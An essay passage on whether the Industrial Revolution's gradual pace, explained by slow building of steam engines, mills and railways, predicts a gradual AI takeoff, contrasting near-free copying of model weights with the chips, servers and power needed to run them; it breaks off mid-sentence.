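# Copyable Software and Slowly Built Physical Capital in Industrial and AI Growth

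## The comparison between industrial machinery and AI software

The Liverpool and Manchester Railway ran for about 31 miles and took four years to build, from 1826 to 1830. Building a second line of the same length meant digging cuttings and laying rails all over again. A trained AI model is a file that can be copied over a network. A large one might hold a trillion numbers at one byte each, or about a terabyte, which a link carrying ten gigabits a second can deliver in under a quarter of an hour.

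The difference between copying software and building machinery matters to how suddenly AI will change the world. Researchers use "takeoff" to mean the period in which advanced AI speeds up technological or economic change, and they disagree about whether it will last decades, a few years or much less. They often compare it to the Industrial Revolution, which began in Britain in the eighteenth century and changed the rate of growth more than almost anything before it. Some people expect a gradual takeoff because the Industrial Revolution took generations. Others answer that industrial growth had to wait for people to build engines, factories and railways, while software can be copied without that delay.

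Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), a long study of how fast AI might transform the economy, lists reasons why the speed matters. A slower takeoff gives people more warning. It gives researchers more time to do safety work on systems that resemble dangerous ones before anyone builds the dangerous ones. AI progress also has more time to spread around the world, so a single company or state is less likely to gain an overwhelming lead.

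### Weights, chips and rival goods

A developer makes a model through training, a very large one-time computation that adjusts the model's numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Using the model then requires loading the weights onto chips and running them, which engineers call inference. A running copy is one instance of the model at work on hardware. Weights stored on a disk do nothing until someone runs them. Training and inference both use compute, which can mean either the processing capacity of chips or the amount of calculation they do.

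Economists call a good nonrival if any number of people can use it at once without using it up. The design of a steam engine is nonrival, since a hundred workshops can build from it. The engine itself is rival, since it cannot pump out two mines at once. An AI model's weights are nonrival like the design, while the chips that run the model are rival like the engine. The capital stock consists of all the engines, mills and track that exist at a given time, and today it also includes chips, data centers and power plants.

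Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* gives rough figures for how much hardware each running copy of an AI system could need. It uses a standard estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second. At the time, an A100, a data center chip made by Nvidia, did about 10^14 and rented for about a dollar an hour. A copy that needed as much compute as a brain would therefore occupy ten chips and cost ten dollars an hour, and a million copies would occupy ten million chips. Real models may need far more or far less compute than a brain, and chips have improved since, but the number of chips needed still grows in proportion to the number of copies running.

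### The argument and the reply

The case against the industrial precedent starts from how cheaply AI workers multiply. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the comparison is with people: starting up millions of AI instances costs much less than training millions of employees. Written out as premises, the argument runs like this:

1. The Industrial Revolution was gradual.
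2. It was gradual because people had to build its engines, mills and railways one at a time.
3. AI is software, and anyone who holds a trained model can copy it in minutes.
4. So the cause of industrial gradualness is missing in the case of AI.
5. So the Industrial Revolution gives no reason to expect a gradual AI takeoff.

The argument works only if the "because" in premise 2 means that slow building was the main cause of gradual industrial change. Suppose inventors also had to work out each machine before anyone could improve on it. Removing the delay in building would then weaken the industrial precedent without cancelling it. Even if the argument succeeds, it only removes a reason to expect gradual change from AI. Anyone who concludes that the change will be abrupt has to explain separately what would make AI's effects so fast.

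The usual objection is to the step from 3 to 4. Copying AI software duplicates a file, but the copies only do work when they run, and running them takes chips, buildings and electricity. People have to produce these, much as they once built engines. Davidson's report distinguishes between tasks AI can "readily perform" and tasks it can "readily automate". AI can readily perform a task if organizations could profitably use it for that task within a year of trying. It can readily automate the task only if there is also enough compute to replace every human worker who does it. In his example, an AI can perform half of all cognitive tasks, but there is only enough compute to run one such system, so almost nobody's job changes.

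The same gap appears in a written debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), two researchers on AI risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a very fast takeoff, supposed that whoever has a working artificial brain can make one a hundred times larger by adding a hundred times as many GPUs, the chips that run most AI models. This assumes the GPUs are available, which is fair if they already exist in bulk when the software arrives (a "hardware overhang") but much less fair if somebody has to manufacture them first. Yudkowsky later asked where today's heavily regulated economy had room for a general AI revolution. Paul Christiano, who leans toward a gradual takeoff, answered with a list of things to build: factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines, then computers and the other components of data centers.

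AI growth also depends on physical capital other than the hardware that runs the copies. Davidson's growth model assumes that cognitive labor cannot fully replace physical inputs, such as the bricks in a house. If physical capital and technology stay fixed, unlimited cognitive labor raises the model's GDP only about fourfold. That would still be an enormous increase, though the figure follows from his assumptions and is not a measurement. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, a more recent analysis of how AI and robots might expand physical production, adds that some kinds of research cannot speed up until people have built the infrastructure for the experiments.

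The comparison depends on two claims that need testing. The first is that industrial growth was gradual because physical capital was slow to build, and the second is that AI escapes this constraint because software can be copied. Either claim could be false even if the other is true. If industrialization was slow mainly because inventions came slowly, easy copying would not remove the main cause of slow growth. If construction was the cause, the pace of AI growth would depend on how long it takes to build chips, data centers and power plants. A delay of two or three years would lead to a very different transition from a delay of thirty.

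### Three durations

"Slow to build" can mean several things, and people who make the argument often switch between them. Lead time is the time from ordering or starting one unit of capital to its first use, which was four years for the Liverpool and Manchester line. Doubling time is how long the whole stock, such as all the railway track in Britain, takes to double. Adoption time is how long it takes for most of the people or firms who could use a technology to get it.

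A stock of machinery can double quickly even when each unit has a long lead time, because builders can work on many units at once. If the stock grows at a steady rate, with a lead time of L years and a doubling time of D years, the units under construction at any moment are those that will enter service over the next L years, and they amount to 2^(L/D) − 1 times the existing stock. With a lead time of one year and a doubling time of ten, builders have the equivalent of about 7% of the existing stock under construction. If both are four years, they have as much under construction as in service. To double the stock every two years with a four-year lead time, they need three times the existing stock under construction. A longer lead time therefore means committing more workers, materials and money up front, and growth slows when any of those run short. Lead time and doubling time are more closely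 linked where builders need the new units to make the next ones.

A technology's stock can double quickly and still be tiny, so fast growth does not imply wide adoption. If 1% of potential users have a technology and that share doubles every two years, reaching half of them takes between five and six doublings, or about eleven years.

Regulation can also delay adoption after everything has been built, and copying software does not shorten that delay. In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky argued that designers can already produce a vaccine in a day, but getting permission to sell it takes years. He expected the same of self-driving cars.

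Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* treats the speed of AI's capabilities and the speed of its effects as separate questions. Regulation and other obstacles could keep very capable systems out of most of the economy and ease only over decades, so a fast rise in capability would have a slow effect. The effects could also grow faster than the capabilities if organizations adopt each better system with less delay than the last. Copying clearly cuts the lead time for the software file to minutes, but the doubling time of the chip stock depends on factories, and adoption time depends on many other things.

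### Hanson's growth modes and Christiano's faster revolution

The economist Robin Hanson used the industrial precedent in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, June 2008). He divided the human past into growth modes, eras in which the economy (or, for the earliest, the population) doubled at roughly fixed intervals.

| Era | Doubling time | Speedup over the era before |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | |
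| Farming | about 900 years | about 250-fold |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60-fold |

Hanson thought machines with human-level minds could set off another such jump. If it were of similar size, he wrote, the world economy would double every week to every month. (Dividing 15 years by 60 and by 250 gives slower doubling times of about three months and three weeks.) When Kling (2008), another economist, quoted the forecast on his blog, a reader asked what a monthly doubling could mean. Kling answered that the economy would produce twice as much "real stuff" each month as the month before, which would be hard to achieve in physical work such as construction.

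Hanson also assumed that the next transition would be as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, relative to the doubling time of the economy before it. The farming economy took 900 years to double, and the switch to industry took a few centuries. Today's economy doubles every 15 years, so an equally gradual switch would bring annual doublings within three years of the first visible break from trend. Two years after that, the economy might have grown a millionfold.

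This makes "gradualist" an ambiguous label. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, another Astral Codex Ten essay, describes Hanson as expecting a gradual change like the earlier revolutions, with inventions building on one another over decades or centuries. In his own article, the decisive part is over in about five years. The two descriptions fit together best if "gradual" means that many people contribute and that no single moment counts as the start.

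Hanson also considered copying. He guessed that the first machine with a human-level mind might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy millions, and the millionth perhaps thousands or less. These prices include hardware, which is presumably why they do not fall to zero.

Christiano gave the gradual view a testable form in 2018. He defined takeoff as slow if world output completes a doubling within some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and likewise for eight years and two, and so on. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) checked historical estimates of world output for exceptions to this pattern. It found them only between 4000 and 3000 BC and, on sparser records, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming, so the Industrial Revolution counts as slow.

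Davidson's table of past doubling times also supports this. It lists 223 years as of 1820, 83 as of 1870 and 33 as of 1913, so the doubling time fell by a factor of a bit over two at each step. He called ratios of two or less "slow" and ratios of four or more "fast", which would put industrialization in between.

Christiano's forecast is still fast. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter on AI risk, credits him with envisioning an Industrial Revolution "10x-100x faster". If the original lasted 150 years, that means between 18 months and 15 years. He also gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to the Astral Codex Ten essay on his debate with Yudkowsky. In the discussion of his essay *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo said that on such a curve, "crazy stuff" would be happening early on.

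The Industrial Revolution may not have been a distinct event of the kind Hanson described. *A note on historical economic growth* compares growth modes like his with an alternative view, in which growth has been accelerating all along. Davidson's table gives that view some support, since the doubling time had already fallen from 1,055 years to 539 by 1500, long before the steam engine. Construction delays therefore cannot fully explain the shape of the growth curve.

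Yudkowsky distrusts arguments from historical precedent because people can pick the Industrial Revolution to predict a slow takeoff, or pick nuclear weapons, Bitcoin or the step from chimpanzees to humans to predict a fast one. Asking what made the precedent slow, and whether AI shares that cause, avoids this problem. Hanson expected smooth change because the economy has so many interacting parts, most of which improve in small steps as people build and use them. Christiano expected it because whoever can build a powerful system could have built a slightly worse one a little earlier, and the worse one would already have been useful. Neither argument depends on how long physical capital takes to build, so the objection that software is easy to copy doesn't refute them. That objection applies to the simpler version of the precedent, in which the industrial economy changed slowly because its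 machines took so long to build.

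## Why steam engines, mills and railways took decades to spread

If industrial growth was gradual because machines were slow to build, the stock of each kind of machine should have grown about as fast as builders could add to it. One way to check is to compare the lead time of a single engine, mill or railway with how long the whole stock took to double.

### Build times and doubling times

A cotton mill could be built in months. Richard Arkwright leased the site of his first water-powered spinning mill, at Cromford in Derbyshire, in August 1771, and by December he was advertising for workers. Factories with steam-driven looms also multiplied quickly once owners wanted them. In his 1823 account, in the Modern History Sourcebook, Richard Guest reported 14 around Manchester in 1818 and 32 in 1821.

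The lead time for steam engines is harder to establish. Matthew Boulton and James Watt's partnership, which sold the best engines of the late eighteenth century, did not make complete engines until it opened its own foundry in 1796. According to Grace's Guide, John Wilkinson had until then supplied most of the cylinders, other firms had made the tubes and piston rods, and customers had found heavy parts such as flywheels locally. A contract for an engine at Hebburn Colliery, which History of Information reproduces, made £631 payable three months after delivery of the materials. The contract doesn't show when the engine was first used, but the payment date is consistent with a machine that took months to put up. One year is a reasonable working figure for the lead time, and two years would not change the argument much.

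Main railway lines took the longest to build. The Liverpool and Manchester took four years. The London and Birmingham, at 112 miles, was more than three times the length but took only about a year more, from its Act of Parliament in 1833 to its full opening in 1838, because contractors worked on many sections at once.

The standard figures for the growth of steam power come from a thesis by John Kanefsky, which the economic historian Nicholas Crafts accepted as broadly accurate in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003). *Transport* (Ville, 2004) gives the length of the railway network. The evidence on power looms is patchier, consisting of Guest's counts up to 1823 and a figure for 1850 from Spartacus Educational's *Power Loom*. The doubling times below are calculated from these figures, assuming steady growth within each period.

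| Stock | Period | Start and end | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam horsepower | 1760–1800 | 5,000 to 35,000 | 14 years |
| | 1800–1830 | 35,000 to 160,000 | 14 years |
| | 1830–1870 | 160,000 to 2,060,000 | 11 years |
| | 1870–1907 | 2,060,000 to 9,659,000 | 17 years |
| Power looms near Manchester | 1818–1821 | about 2,000 to 5,732 | 2 years |
| Power looms in Britain | 1823–1850 | about 10,000 to 250,000 | 6 years |
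| Railway (km) | 1830–1840 | 157 to 2,390 | 2.5 years |
| | 1840–1850 | 2,390 to 9,797 | 5 years |
| | 1850–1860 | 9,797 to 14,603 | 17 years |
| | 1860–1880 | 14,603 to 26,060 | 24 years |
| | 1880–1900 | 26,060 to 30,079 | 97 years |

Steam horsepower went through almost eleven doublings between 1760 and 1907, one every 13 or 14 years on average. If an engine took a year to build, the formula for steady growth given earlier implies that the horsepower under construction at any moment was only about 5% of the existing total (11% if an engine took two years). An industry building engines as fast as it could to meet a shortage would have had far more on order.

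In the 1830s the railway network doubled every two and a half years, while a main line took four or five years to build, so builders must have had at least twice as much line under construction as was open. Growth slowed sharply after 1850, although nothing suggests that a mile of track took longer to lay.

The steam figures have two weaknesses. Crafts points to a gap in the records between 1800, when Watt's patent expired, and 1838, when factory inspectors made their first returns. The unit also changed, from nominal horsepower, which engineers calculated from the size of the cylinder, to indicated horsepower, which measures actual output and is at least 50% higher. Converting the 1830 figure to indicated horsepower would lengthen the doubling time for 1830–1870 from 11 years to about 13.

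Bottomley (2024) poses a larger challenge in *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70*. He listed every fixed engine he could trace in Suffolk, a farming county. For 1850 he found 66 engines with 697 horsepower, while the factory returns recorded three engines with 17 horsepower, mostly because the early returns covered only textile mills. For 1870 he found nearly three times the horsepower in the returns. Scaling up from Suffolk, he estimated the national total for 1870 at about 3.3 million horsepower, 60% above Kanefsky's figure.

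Bottomley considers this estimate cautious because he left out all portable engines and any others he could not date or place. But he assumes that inspectors missed the same proportion of manufacturing steam power everywhere as they did in Suffolk. In Lancashire, large cotton mills used much of the power and had been inspected since the 1830s, so inspectors may well have missed a smaller share there. If his total and the 1830 figure are both right, steam power doubled every nine years between 1830 and 1870. That is faster than historians had thought, but nine years is still many times longer than it took to build an engine.

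### What steam added to growth

Crafts measured steam's effect on the economy with growth accounting, a method that divides the growth of output per worker among its sources. A technology can add to growth in two ways. Workers can have more of the equipment, or the equipment can deliver its service more cheaply. For steam, the sum is:

steam's contribution = (share of national income earned by steam capital × growth of steam capital per worker) + (steam's output as a share of GDP × growth in the efficiency of steam)

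His figures for railways between 1850 and 1870 show how this works. Railway profits were 2.1% of GDP and railway capital per worker grew by 5.9% a year, which gives 0.12 percentage points of growth a year. Railway output was 4% of GDP and its efficiency improved by 3.5% a year, which gives another 0.14. Fixed steam engines added 0.12 more by the same method. The total of 0.38 became 0.41 in the version he later published. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, gives the revised series, in percentage points a year:

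| Period | Total | From cheaper or better steam | From more steam capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

Output per worker grew by about 0.3% a year between 1800 and 1830, and steam supplied around a fifteenth of that. Steam's effect peaked in the third quarter of the nineteenth century, about a hundred years after Watt's invention, according to Crafts's *Steam as a general purpose technology* (2004). Crafts concludes that steam realized its potential only with high-pressure engines after 1850. Steam accounted for two-fifths of the growth in British labor productivity between 1850 and 1870, a figure that Robert Allen's chapter *The steam engine* (2009) cites from the same work.

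These numbers exclude changes that steam made possible elsewhere, such as larger factories in bigger towns, and may undervalue passengers' time. Leunig, in *Time is Money*, counted the hours that trains saved and credited railways with around a sixth of all productivity growth between 1843 and 1912. The value of those hours kept rising until 1912, so including them makes steam's estimated contribution larger but no earlier.

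Steam contributed little to growth before 1830 because it made up little of the capital stock, perhaps 1.5%. Growth accounting alone cannot show whether this was because engines were slow to build or because few people wanted one. The cost of running them helps to decide between these explanations.

### Coal, pressure and water wheels

Early steam engines burned a great deal of coal. In Thomas Newcomen's design, which pumped out mines from the 1710s, cold water condensed the steam inside the cylinder and cooled the metal, so steam had to reheat it on every stroke. Watt's engine, patented in 1769, condensed the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder stayed hot. According to Crafts, producing one horsepower for an hour took about 30 pounds of coal in a Newcomen engine and 12.5 in Watt's.

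Both designs used steam at close to atmospheric pressure. High-pressure steam can keep pushing the piston as it expands, so each pound of coal does more work, but it needs a boiler strong enough not to burst. Arthur Woolf built high-pressure engines early in the nineteenth century for the tin mines of Cornwall, where coal was very expensive. They did not pay in textile mills until the early 1840s, when engineers had developed a stronger boiler. Coal use then fell to 5 pounds by the middle of the century and to 2 pounds by the early twentieth century.

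The cost of steam power followed the same course. For a typical textile mill in the Manchester area, Crafts puts the full yearly cost of one horsepower at £20.40 in both 1800 and 1830, £13.40 in 1850, £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910. The engine itself cost slightly more in 1830 than in 1800, at £60 per horsepower compared with £56.

Assume that interest and wear on a steam engine came to a tenth of its purchase price each year. If mill owners in 1830 could have copied engines for free, as people now copy software, they would have saved £6 of the £20.40 that steam power cost per year. The remaining £14.40, mostly for coal and labor, is close to what steam power cost in 1850 with engines at full price. Free copying would therefore have cut costs by roughly as much as twenty years of technical progress did, which is a real gain but small compared with a delay of a century.

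Many manufacturers also already had a cheaper source of power in the water wheel, which needs no fuel. Crafts (2002) reports in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* that water remained cheaper than steam for most users for a very long time. Steam did not match water in total horsepower until around 1830, when each provided 160,000, and water power kept growing, reaching 230,000 horsepower in 1870. Nick von Tunzelmann, whose history of steam power Crafts relies on, calculated that national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1% lower without Watt's engine.

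Bottomley objects that such calculations assume water could always have replaced steam at some price, when often it could not. A good water wheel gave about 40 horsepower and needed a suitable stretch of river, and nearly every site within five miles of Birmingham had one by about 1700. In 1858 the market town of Bury St Edmunds was advised that the river did not fall far enough to pump its water supply, although the steam engine it then bought had only about 8 horsepower. London's sewage pumps needed more than 2,500 horsepower. The objection is a good one for towns, and it means that steam mattered more than the small savings imply. But it doesn't show that buyers had to wait for engine makers to meet demand, since Bury St Edmunds installed its engine within about a year of taking advice.

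Bottomley's Suffolk figures also suggest that high-pressure engines don't fully explain the spread of steam. The county had only 16 engines in 1837, after which its steam power doubled every six or seven years, well before high-pressure engines were common in industry. Better coastal shipping and a new dock at Ipswich were lowering the price of coal at the time. Steam spread when it became cheap to run, and in places far from a coalfield, cheaper coal may have contributed as much to this as better engines did.

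The spread of steam engines also depended on further inventions. Until the 1780s, steam engines mostly worked pumps, and their up-and-down motion was little use for turning machinery. Kitsikopoulos (2023), in *The Extent of Steam Power Diffusion in Britain, 1774–1800*, finds that hardly anyone outside mining and the iron industry used them before Watt, and that engines with rotary motion greatly widened the range of possible users.

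The power loom took more than twenty years to get working well, then spread quickly. Edmund Cartwright patented one in 1785 and later went bankrupt. Steam-loom factories opened in and around Manchester from 1806, but at first each loom still needed its own weaver. In a passage included in *The Industrial Revolution*, Guest credits better looms, better yarn and a machine for preparing the thread with allowing a teenager to mind two looms and weave three and a half times as much as the best hand weaver. The number of looms around Manchester then doubled in about two years.

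### Savings, mechanics and customers

Earlier historians blamed a shortage of capital. In *Capital and Steam Power*, extracted on The Hopkin Thomas Project, John Lord reasoned that any business able to afford a Boulton and Watt engine must have had a large amount of capital. He also thought that the firm had built practically every engine in the country before 1800, but later research has undermined this claim. Adam Matthew Publications' *Industrial Revolution* puts the firm's output by 1800 at just over 500, while a survey by Kanefsky and Robey, cited by Bottomley, counts about 2,500 engines built in Britain during the eighteenth century. Most buyers chose an engine other than Watt's, often a cheaper one.

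Britain had enough savings for more engines. At £60 per horsepower, replacing all the steam engines in the country in 1830 would have cost about £9.6 million. In 1847 alone, according to The Property Chronicle, investors put £44 million into railways. Individual firms may still have lacked money, because a mill owner who wanted a £1,200 engine could not easily raise it from strangers and might have to pay within months of delivery. That would have slowed some buyers, but it hardly explains why steam cost the same to use in 1830 as in 1800.

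The case for scarce savings is stronger for the economy as a whole. Allen argues that the new inventions raised the demand for capital, but most saving came out of profits, so investment could catch up only after profits had taken a larger share of national income. Wages stagnated in the meantime. The capital stock did grow slowly. Crafts's 2020 paper puts its growth at 1.7% a year between 1800 and 1830 and 2.9% between 1830 and 1860, which implies doubling times of 41 and 24 years.

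If capital was becoming scarcer, profits should have risen. Allen estimated that they rose from 26% of national income in 1800 to 47% in 1860. Crafts adjusted wages by the prices of everything the economy produced, where Allen had used the cost of living, and found a rise from 26% to only 31%. On his figures, the rate of profit on capital was 15% in 1800, 14% in 1830 and 17% in 1860. This counts against a worsening shortage in the decades when steam was spreading slowly. However, Crafts calculated profits as what was left after wages and rents, so any mistake in those affects his profit figures. A 14% return was also several times what government bonds paid, as one would expect if good projects were short of money. The dispute is not settled, but it concerns all capital, including mills, houses and roads, and steam engines were a very small part of that total.

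Skilled mechanics were scarce at the start. Arkwright advertised for clockmakers in December 1771 because few other people could cut accurate gears. Until the early 1780s, only four British ironworks could supply a cast-iron cylinder for a steam engine. Boulton began training his own workmen, and he told the engineer John Smeaton that his works would be able to make all the engines the country was likely to want soon. He was trying to discourage competitors, so his claim is not very reliable evidence.

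Later output figures suggest that he was not far wrong about capacity. *The Record of the Steam Engine* credits the firm's Soho works with 1,164 engines up to January 1824, about 24 a year, and only 441 over the next thirty years. Soho's annual output fell just as the national stock was growing faster, presumably because it had lost business to rivals. By the 1850s, even farming districts had engine makers. Bottomley quotes an estimate that the five leading firms in East Anglia built portable engines totalling 40,000 horsepower between 1855 and 1859. Many of these engines went abroad, but their combined power was comparable to all the steam power in Britain in 1800. A shortage of mechanics could explain slow growth in the 1770s, but hardly in the 1850s. Know-how also had to spread from workshop to workshop, which took time even though knowledge is nonrival.

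The remaining explanation is limited demand, which is hard to separate from cost because it mostly reflected how expensive steam was and how few uses it had so far. Boulton wrote in 1781 that people in London, Manchester and Birmingham were "steam mill mad", but textiles, metals and machine making employed only 13.4% of the workforce as late as 1851. In most other trades, either nobody had yet invented the machinery that an engine would drive or coal cost too much to make it worthwhile.

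### The railway boom of the 1840s

Railways are the best evidence that capital limited how fast these technologies spread, because they needed so much of it. A mile cost about £35,000 to build in the 1840s, as much as nearly 600 horsepower of steam engines at 1830 prices. Odlyzko (2024), in *The railway mania of the 1860s and financial innovation*, identifies three great investment booms, in the 1830s, 1840s and 1860s, and puts investment in the later two at 15 to 20% of a year's GDP. A rough check gives a higher figure for the 1840s. Companies opened about 4,400 miles between 1844 and 1850, which at £35,000 a mile comes to £153 million, nearly 30% of Crafts's (2002) figure of £523 million for GDP in 1850.

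Spending on British railways peaked in 1847 at £44 million, about 8% of GDP. Odlyzko estimates that the lines then employed about twice as many laborers as the British Army had men. Almost all the money came from individual investors, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters. The network doubled from about 2,500 miles in 1845 to 5,100 in 1848, even though a single main line took four or five years to build. About a third of the railway mileage Britain ever built was in use within twenty years of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway's opening.

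The railway boom did strain Britain's savings. At its height, Parliament passed 272 railway Acts, and promoters proposed 9,500 miles of new route, far more than companies had opened by 1850. Britain had a severe financial crisis in 1847, which contemporaries partly blamed on the railways' constant calls for cash. Money and labor limit construction at this pace.

Still, poor returns did more to end the boom than any shortage of savings. The lines of the 1830s had paid well, and investors in the 1840s hoped for dividends of 10%. But revenue per mile fell from about £3,500 in 1845 to £2,100 in 1850, because the new lines ran through places with less traffic. Ordinary shares paid an average of 1.83% in 1850, less than government bonds. According to Odlyzko, towns still wanted railways afterwards, but hardly anyone would buy ordinary shares in them. Investors did have money, since they were buying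 railway bonds that paid nearly 5%. When financiers found less obvious ways to raise capital in the 1860s, the network grew from 10,000 to 15,000 miles in a decade.

The 1840s therefore show how fast Victorian Britain could build when people expected to make money from it. Those expectations were often wrong, but the railways remained. Nobody tried to install steam engines nearly this fast in 1800 or 1830, when most manufacturers would have lost money on them from the first day.

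### How much of the delay was construction

If the stock of steam engines had doubled every three years, as the railways did between 1845 and 1848, the eleven doublings between 1760 and 1907 would have taken about 33 years instead of 147. At the pace of the Suffolk engines after 1837, they would have taken about 70 years, but that pace also reflects how quickly customers decided to buy. This suggests that construction explains roughly a quarter of the time steam took to spread, and surely less than half. The estimate is crude. The ironworks of 1760 could not have sustained three-year doublings for long, whatever the demand. But engines were cheap enough that a lack of money would seldom have limited construction. Even the whole stock of 1907 would have cost about £145 million at 1910 prices, less than the railways of the 1840s.

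The claim that industrial change was gradual because machines took so long to build mostly fails for steam engines and power looms, but it fits the early railways fairly well. Between 1830 and 1850 the locomotive worked, the main routes looked profitable, and the network grew about as fast as companies could raise money and build the lines. This was the only major case in which slow construction held back a technology that was otherwise ready.

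Invention also depended partly on construction. Engineers improved steam engines largely by building them and watching how they ran, and Woolf's high-pressure engines worked in Cornish mines for decades before scientists could explain why they used so little coal. If Britain had built engines faster, it would probably have had better ones sooner. Some of the delay that looks technical may therefore be due to slow building, but no one has worked out how much.

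## What copying a trained model does and does not supply

Free copies of steam engines would have saved a Manchester mill owner in 1830 less than a third of the cost of steam power. Anyone who holds a trained AI model can copy it almost for free, but this may also save only part of the cost of using the model.

### From the file to the first answer

In October 2026 the French company Mistral released the weights of its Mistral Large 4 model, a trillion numbers in all. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that Mistral put them on Hugging Face, a website for downloading models. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that training took about two months on 4,000 Nvidia GPUs. People who download the weights don't have to repeat those nearly 6 million GPU-hours of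 training.

At one byte per number, the file is about a terabyte. A 100-gigabit link, of the kind that connects servers in a data center, moves it in 80 seconds, while a one-gigabit home connection takes a little over two hours. If every site that has the file keeps sending it to new sites, one at a time, over 100-gigabit links, the number of stored copies passes a million in 27 minutes. It doubles every 80 seconds, whereas British steam horsepower took 13 or 14 years to double.

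Before the model can run, a server has to load the weights into its GPUs' fast memory, because reading them from disk for every word would be far too slow. No single GPU has enough of this memory. Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs, lists 141 gigabytes for Nvidia's H200 and 192 for the newer B200. Its competitor Thunder Compute estimates that Mistral's previous large model, which has 675 billion weights, needs around 710 gigabytes at one byte per weight, including a small allowance for overhead. At the same ratio, Large 4 would need about 1,050 gigabytes. Eight H200s have 1,128, which is barely enough, and eight B200s have 1,536. If the server's disks deliver 10 gigabytes a second, loading takes under two minutes, and starting the rest of the software usually takes a few more.

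Large 4 uses only 49 billion of its trillion numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word), which greatly reduces the amount of calculation. The next token may use a different 49 billion, so the whole terabyte still has to stay in memory.

The GPUs answer a request by processing the user's text and then producing the reply one token at a time. For each token, they fetch weights from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Engineers therefore process many users' requests together so that they can share each fetch. Each conversation also needs its own memory to keep track of the text so far. Eight B200s have about 480 gigabytes left for this after loading Large 4, which limits how many conversations they can handle at once.

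### What one deployment needs

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), an analysis of how fast a fully automated economy could grow, estimates that a server with eight current GPUs costs about $275,000. Adding its share of the building, cooling, power equipment and networking brings the total to $425,000. The server draws about 12 kilowatts, roughly the average electricity use of ten American homes.

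| | Stored copy of Large 4 | Running deployment of Large 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 1 terabyte of disk space | 8 GPUs with about 1.5 terabytes of fast memory |
| Cost of equipment | a few hundred dollars at most | about $425,000 |
| Power | almost none | about 12 kilowatts |
| Time to add one more | 80 seconds | minutes on an idle server, otherwise as long as it takes to get a server |
| A million of them | 27 minutes of copying, given the disks | 8 million GPUs, $425 billion and 12 gigawatts |

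A million deployments would be far more than people need for chatting, because each can serve hundreds of users at once. The Chinese company DeepSeek published figures for one day of its service in early 2025. It used an average of about 227 servers, each with eight GPUs, to produce 168 billion tokens of output at 20 to 22 tokens a second for each user. On average, each server was therefore handling about 400 conversations at any moment. If a typical subscriber had a reply in progress for 15 minutes a day, spread evenly around the clock, one server could support almost 40,000 subscribers.

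DeepSeek's model used 37 billion numbers per token. Large 4 uses a third more, but it can run on faster chips, so several hundred conversations per server is a reasonable guess for it too. DeepSeek got its results partly by spreading the model across many servers, so a customer with a single server would probably do worse.

AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, need much more. In the coding tests that Mistral reports, models use millions of tokens per task. Most of these tokens are usually text that the agent rereads at each step. DeepSeek's servers each handled about 3.4 billion input and output tokens a day. With a similar mix of input and output, a server could complete around 700 tasks a day at 5 million tokens per task.

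"Running copy" can therefore mean either a set of weights in memory or one of the jobs those weights are handling, of which there may be 400. People who talk about millions of AI copies usually mean the jobs. Counted that way, a million running copies of a model like DeepSeek's would need about 20,000 GPUs. Davidson's example, in which each copy needs as much compute as a human brain, came to ten million. But his example was about systems that could do an employee's whole job, and a chat at 21 tokens a second isn't equivalent to a human employee.

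*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates the hardware needed for such systems. It considers a server that does 30 × 10^15 calculations a second and assumes, like Davidson, that a brain does 10^15. The server can run all 8,760 hours of the year, while a person works about 2,000, so it could replace about 130 workers. If their work is worth $30 an hour, the server would pay for itself within weeks. But plausible estimates for the brain span four orders of magnitude. If the true figure is a hundred times higher, a server replaces only one or two workers, and replacing each one takes several hundred thousand dollars of equipment. How much work existing chips could do depends heavily on how much compute it takes to match a person, which falls as engineers find more efficient methods.

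The weights are nonrival however many people use them, but the servers that run them have limited capacity. A server with spare capacity can handle one more user at almost no extra cost, but once it is full, either someone has to wait or everyone gets worse service. An hour of GPU time spent on one customer's job can't be used again. Eighty-two deployments of Large 4, each on eight GPUs, would use as many chip-hours in a year as Mistral used to train it.

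Most of the cost of running a model is for equipment. If the $425,000 of server and data center lasts five years and electricity costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, the equipment costs $85,000 a year and the electricity about $8,400, leaving out staff and interest. Servers account for $55,000 of the equipment cost, so free servers would cut the total by about 60%. If the data centers were free too, the saving would be about 90%. Either saving is far larger than the one free engines would have given the Manchester mill owner.

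The price of AI work therefore depends heavily on how many chips exist and how much work each can do. Slow construction was a minor reason steam engines spread gradually, but it could matter a great deal for AI.

### Designs, mechanics and engines

Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and software*, offer a way to compare the industrial and AI eras. They argue that all production needs a physical action and a set of instructions for it. They use "hardware" for what performs the action, including muscles, machines and computer chips, and "software" for what provides the instructions, whether in human brains or in programs. People and machines can replace each other within either category, but neither category can fully replace the other. Output is zero if either is missing.

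How far extra software can make up for a lack of hardware depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. Growiec and colleagues expect it to lie between zero and one. Suppose it is one half and the two inputs have equal weight. Output is then

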